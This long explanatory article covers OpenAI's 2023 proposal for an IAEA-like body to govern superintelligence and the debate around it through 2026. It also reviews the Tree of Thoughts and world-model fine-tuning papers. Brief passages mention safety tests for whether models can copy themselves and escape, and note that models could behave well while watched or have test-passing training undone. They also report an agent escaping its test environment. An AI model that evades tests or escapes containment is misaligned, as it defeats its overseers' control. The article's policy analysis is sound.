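# OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" and the debate over algorithmic progress, late May 2023

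## AI and its regulation in late May 2023

On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a short post entitled "Governance of superintelligence". They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. A limit on computing power makes sense if the most dangerous systems need the most of it. In the same month, though, researchers were publishing methods that improved language models' results without making the models larger.

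Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the proposal and the worry together three days later. He is a New York writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. In his weekly AI newsletter, he covers products, papers, policy news and social media quarrels, quoting them at length and judging each one. He thinks opposition to regulation is usually the right instinct, but he makes an exception for advanced AI because he takes seriously its existential risk, the chance that it kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future.

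Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #13: Potential Algorithmic Improvements*, opened with two new papers that each applied a familiar human habit of thought to a language model and reported large gains. From these he inferred a "gigantic overhang" of obvious ideas that nobody had yet taken the time to try. If progress came mostly from such ideas, and their inventors published them freely, he saw no way to stop it. He still praised OpenAI for aiming at "the one choke point we have available to us", the large training runs that produce the strongest models. These views are in tension, because controlling large training runs loses its value if better algorithms offer a way around it. Two papers are also thin evidence for an overhang, and Mowshowitz himself said he did not see others treating one of them as a big deal.

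OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, on 14 March. Later that month an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful models. By late May the pace had slowed a little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, asked whether he was imagining two weeks without a major breakthrough, and Mowshowitz agreed that things seemed slow. The heads of AI companies had visited the White House early in May, and federal agencies had promised to use existing civil rights and consumer law against harmful products. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules. European lawmakers were further along with their AI Act, a draft law that would sort uses of AI by risk and ban some of them.

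### Why regulators looked at large training runs

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters. To train one, developers feed it text, have it predict the next fragment of a word (a token), and adjust the parameters after each batch so that later predictions come out slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A standard approximation for models of this family is

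training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). A specialised chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about a century to do that many, or five weeks if a thousand of them shared the work.

This arithmetic is most of the case for compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and computing power it needs. Anyone who wants to train a leading model must first buy thousands of chips, assemble them in one place and find the electricity to run them. Few firms can do this, and few make the chips. Inspectors can also count chips and operations before a dangerous model exists, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy almost for free. Altman also told senators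 that month that international standards might be workable because of the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive chips and the power of the United States over the companies, though he said the idea "sounds on its face" impractical (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

AI systems improve through more computing power, but also through more efficient designs, cleaner data and better ways of using a trained model. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer with 500 chips can do what used to take 1,000, and a legal limit set in FLOP does not account for the gain. Methods also give inspectors little to count, since a method can be shared in a ten-page paper.

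### Altman's testimony of 16 May

OpenAI's post repeated much of what Altman had told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee six days earlier. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, opened that hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had rendered in his voice. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb. Altman replied in his opening statement that it could be a "printing press moment", but that governments would have to step in as models grew more powerful. He suggested that the United States combine licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities.

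Altman gave his fullest proposal for regulation when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. According to the U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, which a model would have to pass before release. He also wanted independent experts to audit compliance, rather than leaving that judgment to the company or the agency alone.

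Most of this was meant for future systems rather than the products of 2023. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, Altman answered that current models did not need one and that he was thinking of the approach of AGI. Senator Jon Ossoff then pressed him on where a law should set the threshold. Altman said the easiest way would be to use an amount of compute, which legislators would have to revise as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and offered two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that can help create novel biological agents. He wanted start-ups, open-source projects and individual researchers below the threshold to carry on under a different and lighter framework.

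The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, supported it and also called for a safety review before wide release, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, and a monitoring body that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for what her company called precision regulation, in which the law governs particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. But when Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised body alongside existing regulators, she answered "absolutely", so IBM was closer to OpenAI than her answer to Graham suggested. Their main difference was over what would trigger the rules. Under IBM's scheme, the strictest rules would not apply to a very powerful model until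 someone put it to a high-risk use.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a Washington think tank, objected that no single agency should regulate all AI, just as none regulates all human decisions. Omaar argued that harm in consumer finance has little in common with harm elsewhere, and that regulators need to know their industry. This is a good argument against one regulator for every chatbot and credit-scoring program, but a weaker one against licensing a handful of the largest models, because the harms feared from those models come from general abilities and aren't specific to any industry.

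Others were suspicious of companies asking to be regulated. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation, and the columnist Brad Polumbo took that as a sign that something sinister was going on. The charge was regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Altman's explicit exemption for small developers weakens this charge, as several people whom Mowshowitz quoted pointed out, but does not refute it. Altman told Booker that relatively few companies would be able to build models at the leading edge, and that this had advantages because governments would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus thought the same concentration risked creating an oligarchy whose systems quietly shape what people believe. Licensing only the largest models would spare start-ups, but it could still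 benefit the few firms that hold licences.

Altman's emphasis later changed. When he next testified in Congress, at a May 2025 hearing about the race with China, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI, Fortune (2025) reported.

### The week of 22 May

On the morning of the OpenAI post, a fake picture of black smoke beside a building supposedly near the Pentagon spread across Twitter. It had first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted QAnon conspiracy material. The Russian state network RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and an account with a paid verification mark that posed as part of Bloomberg News all shared it. Just after 10 a.m. in New York, the S&P 500 was down about 0.3%, its low for the session to that point. It recovered after officials in Arlington, Virginia, denied any explosion. The Los Angeles Times article *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon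 blast went viral* (2023) and an Associated Press report, reprinted by the Jamaica Observer as *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*, both give the 0.3% figure, which was about 13 points with the index near 4,200. A post that Mowshowitz reproduced put the fall at 30 points, more than twice as much, and the swing in market value at $500 billion.

Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that the fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers, a typical flaw of AI-generated images, but no one established that AI had made it. Mowshowitz thought the incident was close to an ideal warning because its lesson was clear and only people who had traded on false news lost money.

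Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, published the essay "How Rogue AIs May Arise" on the same day. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behaviour could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity and possibly endanger the species. Mowshowitz recommended the essay as a strong account of how such systems might develop. Bengio's standing mattered as much as his reasoning, because it was becoming harder to dismiss fear of rogue AI as a concern of outsiders. Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister of Israel, was also calling for an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

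Investors, meanwhile, were funding more capable models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with safety as its declared purpose, announced on 23 May that it had raised $450 million. Spark Capital led the round, and Google and the venture arms of Salesforce and Zoom took part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". Mowshowitz wondered why the sum was not larger. He also thought that the company's shorter announcement on Twitter, which put products first, did not sound like a firm that prioritized safety.

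The White House issued an updated plan for federal AI research that day, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, the plan lists "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks, and describes such risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research. The passage comes at the end of a section on building safe AI and does not commit anyone to action. According to NITRD (2023), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, the update keeps relevant text from the 2016 and 2019 plans. Its one new strategy concerns international collaboration in AI research.

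On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in London. Their joint statement said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as quoted in The National (2023). The Reuters report in the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) gives the same list, so Mowshowitz was wrong to write that the statement did not mention existential risks. He was more accurate in finding little else in it. The participants discussed safety measures, voluntary steps by the companies and international coordination, but announced no rule. A newspaper article that week by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was more cautious. Pichai asked for regulation that balances innovation against potential harms, and did not mention the possibility of catastrophe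 in the passages that Mowshowitz quoted.

On the same visit to London, Altman said less diplomatically that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would cease operating in the European Union if it could not. The news site Quartz called this a threat to leave. Mowshowitz read it as a warning, and found it odd that OpenAI believed its products were legal in the EU even then. On 26 May Altman wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave. His position on the Act was compatible with his testimony of ten days before, though critics could now hold the episode against him. He had asked for strict rules on future models above a high threshold, while the European draft would have placed duties on models that OpenAI was already selling.

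Despite the talk of licences and agencies, Mowshowitz could find nobody turning Altman's suggestion into legislative language. He tentatively planned to have Balsa, his small policy institute, look into drafting some, and could hardly believe that the job might fall to him.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google at the start of the month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies were still building larger models, also signed, six days after their meeting with Sunak.

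## The international authority that OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) begins with a forecast. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that people can't just wait and react to a possible existential risk, and gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier examples. OpenAI's leaders have since become more definite about dates. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, less than five years after the forecast. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, the post Sutskever held in 2023.

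### What the post proposed

"Governance of superintelligence" called for the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested two ways. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of. Or the developers could remain separate and agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit the growth of capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year. The post gave no rate, and no unit in which to express one. A limit of 30% a year, for example, would require a way to decide when one model is 30% more capable than another.

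"Governance of superintelligence" proposed "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The new organisation could inspect the systems of any project above a threshold, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a developer deployed a model and set how securely the developer had to guard it. The authors thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that this could work. They wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say. Their list of powers does not include stopping a training run, although it ends in "etc." Elsewhere, they mention licences among the burdens that smaller developers should be spared.

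Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the future regime before any treaty existed, and individual countries could then write it into law. Companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" would stay free of licences and audits, as Altman had told the Senate. OpenAI judged the risks of the systems of 2023 to be about as serious as those of other internet technologies, and feared that rules for ordinary products would draw attention away from the dangerous ones.

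"Governance of superintelligence" also says that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", though OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this. Three days later, OpenAI announced a small first experiment, ten grants of $100,000 each for teams working on democratic procedures.

The post ends with two reasons for building superintelligence at all. The first is the expected benefit in education, creative work and economic growth. The second is that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is rising. According to the post, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

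### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA dates from 1957, and its best-known work rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare all their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check the declarations by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and leaving cameras in storage halls. If the figures do not match, or a state turns inspectors away, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. Only the Council can impose sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

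Large clusters of AI chips, like nuclear material, are scarce and hard to hide. But inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs (the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a figure of 8 kilograms), and that amount doesn't change, because it depends on physics. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, and the amount falls as methods improve. A thief could also copy a finished model, which is impossible with plutonium.

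The politics are harder still, because the treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, open only the civil sites they choose to offer. An authority for superintelligence would have to begin with these two countries, which can both veto Security Council action. OpenAI also wanted the authority to have more power than the IAEA. National regulators license reactors, and the IAEA's safety standards are mostly advice, whereas the proposed authority would have given orders about private companies' products.

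Two groups of researchers published other designs that summer. In one, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues divided the work among four possible bodies. An expert commission would establish what scientists agree on, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership would spread access to the technology, and a joint project would do safety research. Only the governance organisation resembles the IAEA, and the paper describes monitoring as a possible later role for it. Miles Brundage, who is named in the OpenAI post's acknowledgements, co-wrote the paper.

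Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (August 2023), proposed that an international body certify jurisdictions instead of inspecting companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the body would check that its rules and enforcement met a common standard, as existing organisations do for civil aviation and money laundering. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries advanced chips. Because the penalties would be trade restrictions, enforcement would not need the Security Council, which solves one problem of the IAEA model. The proposal would work less well against a country whose market is too big to shut out, and it does not cover military AI.

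*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) later suggested an alternative based on ownership. Corporations would build AGI under a framework set by government, with shareholders all over the world and safeguards against expropriation. Foreign investors would then share in the gains, which might reduce rivalry between states. Treaties could supplement the model but are not required. The proposal is better at distributing profits than at establishing who can stop an unsafe project.

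### The dispute over OpenAI's motives and wording

Many readers accused OpenAI of regulatory capture, or a "ladder pull" against smaller rivals. Altman answered with an analogy, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #13*. He said that solar panels are not dangerous and hardly need regulating, while nuclear plants do, and that it should be possible to discuss rules for nuclear plants without threatening "the little guy". Yudkowsky also defended Altman, though he would have preferred much harsher measures. He thought the proposal was "straightforwardly not the move for regulatory capture", since it put humanity's interests ahead of OpenAI's short-term ones, and said it deserved some applause.

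Mowshowitz agreed about the intent but was less sure of the result. He wrote that regulations always get twisted in favour of insiders, and that some of this would happen here whatever Altman wanted. His own worry was that the plan might be too relaxed about open-source models. OpenAI's later position fits the ladder theory poorly, since a firm trying to keep out rivals would want heavier rules. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) instead asked for minimal additional burdens on most developers and on almost all uses of AI at "around today's capability levels". But OpenAI had also exempted the systems that existed in 2023, and the systems available by 2025 were far stronger, so the threshold had moved up along with its products.

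Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, attacked the claim that superintelligence cannot be stopped. He mocked it as a statement about an external force by "the guy currently building the thing right in front of you". Mowshowitz added that, to the extent the claim was true, it was largely OpenAI's fault. But rivals would carry on if OpenAI closed, so OpenAI's responsibility does not settle whether the claim is true. A better objection is that the authority proposed in the post would have to find every large project to limit its yearly growth rate. The same inspectors could enforce a rate of zero, although a ban would give states more reason to cheat.

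Brian Chau, a critic of AI regulation, thought the proposal's wording was dangerously loose. He warned that American officials treat almost any application as "development", and that they habitually subsidise research while restricting the public's access to its results. He argued that such a policy would destroy the economic benefits of AI and do nothing to stop AGI. Mowshowitz replied that Altman had clearly said he wanted to restrict the training of large new models and allow new uses of small ones. That is a fair account of Altman's general position, but Chau had a case against the text, because the powers it explicitly proposes cover inspection, testing, security and deployment, and a government could use all of them without slowing any training run.

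Yudkowsky criticized testing because a developer could train a model not to copy itself and pass the test, but someone could then undo that training in five minutes with cheap fine-tuning. He added that a real AGI could behave well while people watched, and that a superintelligence might kill everyone from inside the laboratory before certification began. The commenter he was answering conceded these points but still wanted the tests, as a warning that might gain a few years.

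On the whole, Mowshowitz thought the post "about as good as such a document could reasonably be expected to be". His one serious complaint was that, after two reasons for building superintelligence, it didn't give the third he expected, that OpenAI believed it could manage the risks, and why. The post did list the technical ability to make superintelligence safe as one of its three requirements and called it an open research question, but it did not estimate how hard the question is or say what should happen if nobody answers it in time. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, with Sutskever as one of its two leaders, to solve the problem within four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned.

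### Voluntary, national and international steps by December 2026

The voluntary stage has gone furthest. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. The signatories did not rule out legislation, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is close to the first step that OpenAI described in 2023, and it gives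 no outsider the power to refuse permission for anything.

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. OpenAI now wants Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models by CAISI, the federal centre that already tests some of them under voluntary agreements. In the same policy agenda, it supports overriding state laws that address the same risks.

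The European Union has come closer to having the powers described in the post. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Foreign companies that sell in Europe must comply too. But these duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer that kept its strongest model for its own research might escape them. This is a serious gap for superintelligence, because the most dangerous model may be unreleased.

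No international authority exists, though OpenAI has kept asking for one. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the United States could use its lead to build a global body in which China might take part. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compared the proposed body to the IAEA. In June Altman and Pachocki wrote that such an organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. By July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Altman was proposing "a US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. The forum would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Similarly, states that give up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

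In September he took the case to the UN Security Council and urged countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Shared standards are a more modest goal than an authority that can inspect. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same month, asks for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, again with the United States in the lead.

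The American government has shown little interest in anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Talks with China have gone a little better. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" that Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Reporting accidents to each other would be useful, but neither government has agreed to admit the other's inspectors.

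### The return of the growth limit

The yearly cap on capability attracted little attention in 2023. The idea came back in the summer of 2026, when companies believed they were close to automating AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that the world did not yet have the technical or governance tools to do this. Sutskever, who had long since left OpenAI, contributed a comment.

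Altman and Brockman returned to the idea on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary on the essay, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

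Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should make this commitment. In 2023 they had treated superintelligence as almost inevitable. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. But the commitment remains unenforceable, and the company that made it would judge when control was at risk.

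Dario Amodei published his plan on the same day, as a sequel to his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That essay had set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. The order is almost the same as OpenAI's in 2023. The sequel adds principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

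The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It found that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably so small because research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Waiting periods had a larger effect in the group's model. If companies kept to 14 days throughout, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and if they kept to 60 to 90 days, it would come about two months later. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer period generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

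Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was scathing about Amodei's second essay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After reading the second, he thought the proposed speed was closer to 85. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2023.

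Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones by Amodei's figures, so the United States could not slow down for years on its own without losing its lead. If Lifland is right, a safe slowdown depends on an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides keep it.

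## The new methods published that month

The title of Mowshowitz's *AI #13* refers to two papers published about a week earlier, neither of which needed a large training run. One had GPT-4 search for an answer instead of giving the first one it reached. The other trained small language models in a simulated house.

### Tree of Thoughts

A language model writes tokens one at a time and can't delete them, so in a puzzle it commits to a first step before working out where that step leads. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write intermediate steps before its answer, helps with many problems but doesn't fix a bad first step. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an idea from the 1950s, when Newell, Shaw and Simon began to describe problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions.

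An ordinary program runs the search. It prompts the model to propose several next steps from a partial solution, then prompts it separately to rate the resulting positions. The program keeps the best few and repeats the process from them. For longer problems, it instead follows the most promising branch until the model rates it hopeless, then backs up and tries the next one. The model needs no further training, but for each kind of problem a person has to decide what counts as a step and write the prompts.

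The main test was the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Each step is one operation on two numbers.

1. The model proposes first steps. Among them might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. It rates each position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". With 4, 4 and 10, a quick trial finds 4 × (10 − 4) = 24, so the position deserves "sure". No combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, so a good rating discards it.
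3. The program keeps up to five positions and asks for second steps. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, while 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10, a dead end.
4. The last step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the full answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

A chain of thought that opened with "4 + 9" would have lost this game at once. Around 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts had in fact already failed after the first step. Yao and colleagues used 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks them by how long people take, with these results:

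| Method (all with GPT-4) | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one attempt | 7.3% | – |
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 4.0% | – |
| Chain of thought, most common of 100 answers | 9.0% | – |
| Plain prompt, up to 10 rounds of correction | 27% | – |
| Plain prompt, best of 100 attempts | 33% | $0.13 |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 attempts | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one position | 45% | – |
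| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five positions | 74% | $0.74 |

The best-of-100 figures are a fairer baseline for the search's 74% than the 4% quoted in the abstract. They count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right, which is reasonable for a game in which anyone can check an answer. By that measure, the search's lead over chain of thought shrinks to 25 points, and each solved puzzle costs about the same, $1.00 with the search and $0.96 with repeated attempts. A conventional program can solve the puzzles without a language model, since there are at most 3,888 sequences of operations to try.

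On other tasks the gains were smaller or less clear. In 20 mini crosswords, Tree of Thoughts got 60% of the words right, against less than 16% for chain of thought, but completed only four puzzles. The model sometimes rejected correct words it didn't recognize, such as the obsolete "agend", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". In a creative writing task that GPT-4 both wrote and graded, Tree of Thoughts scored 7.56 out of 10 and chain of thought 6.93, but having the model revise a plain draft scored 7.67. On GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose only from 86% to 90%. Yao and colleagues said they had chosen their three main tasks because they were hard for GPT-4.

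The method also depended on a strong model, since the search can only choose among steps that the model proposes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, solved 19% of the Game of 24 puzzles with the same search. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, the pair solved 64%, compared with 31% when the roles were reversed.

### Practice in a simulated house

*Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) addressed the mistakes that models trained only on text make about simple physical situations, such as how many objects are on a table after people have moved them around. The "world model" of the title is VirtualHome, a household simulator in which characters walk around and grab, open and put down objects while the software tracks where everything is.

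The researchers gathered experience there in two ways. For planning, they gave a search program a goal such as "fork on table, plate on table" and stored the plans it found. The program earned 2 points for achieving part of the goal and lost 0.1 for every time step, which discouraged pointless actions. For random exploration, they let one or more characters wander and handle objects, and recorded each object's path. They turned these records into four kinds of exercise: write a plan for an activity, name the activity from its plan, count the objects in a place, and list the rooms an object has passed through.

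The language models then went through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, on these exercises. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of memory and can damage what the model already knows. Xiang and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. These leave each large matrix of parameters W* frozen and add the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

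W = W* + BA

and training changes only B and A. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, whereas B and A together have 65,536 at the rank of 8 that the researchers used.

They added a penalty called elastic weight consolidation, which protects old knowledge. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new exercises, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i before fine-tuning and θᵢ its value now. Fᵢ measures how much the parameter matters for the original task of predicting text. It is the average squared gradient of the error on that task, and a gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the parameter moves. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. A parameter with a large Fᵢ is therefore expensive to move, while an unimportant one can change almost freely. With adapters, θᵢ − θᵢ* is simply an entry of BA, so there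 is no need to store a second full copy of the model.

Training needed only one gaming graphics card and took 40 minutes for GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, and 220 minutes for GPT-J, with 6 billion. A later version of the paper added two 13-billion-parameter models, OPT and LLaMA. The abstract reports an average improvement of 64.28% on 18 tasks and says that the small models match or even outperform ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

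The 64.28% is a relative gain, so low starting scores inflate it. GPT-J's score for tracking an object's path rose from 34 to 99 out of 100, but its score for recognising activities barely changed from 88. On the 11 tests the researchers built, it gained about 17 points on average. Many of these tests closely resembled the training exercises. Path tracking had the same form as in training, and the planning tests asked the same kind of question and compared the answers with human-written plans. But the models hadn't simply memorised the activities, since GPT-J also improved from 34 to 50 on plans for activities absent from its training. Human judges found that 62% of its plans would work, up from 24%.

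The fine-tuned GPT-J beat ChatGPT on 7 of the 11 tests, four of them variants of plan writing. The most revealing test asked which object was *irrelevant* to an activity, because a model that merely associates words tends to fail it. ChatGPT scored 88% and the fine-tuned GPT-J 40%, while fine-tuning lowered LLaMA's score from 43% to 30%. On bAbI, an older set of short reasoning questions, ChatGPT won six of the eight categories. Xiang and colleagues had shown an efficient way to teach a model particular household skills with little damage to its general command of language, but they would have needed better results on the less familiar questions to show that it had gained a general understanding of the physical world.

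That December, *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) included such training in a wider programme that also called for models that learn from video and social interaction. The original method remained limited to one simulated household, though its adapters were later used more widely than its simulator.

### QLoRA and Sophia

Two papers of 23 May that the newsletter did not discuss dealt more directly with the memory and compute needed for training. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored the frozen part of a model in 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 and trained adapters on top. This cut the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on one professional chip. In *Sophia*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict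 text. Their optimizer, the rule that adjusts parameters after each batch, estimates the curvature of the error in each direction and takes smaller steps where it is high. They reported that it needed half the compute of Adam, the standard optimizer, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

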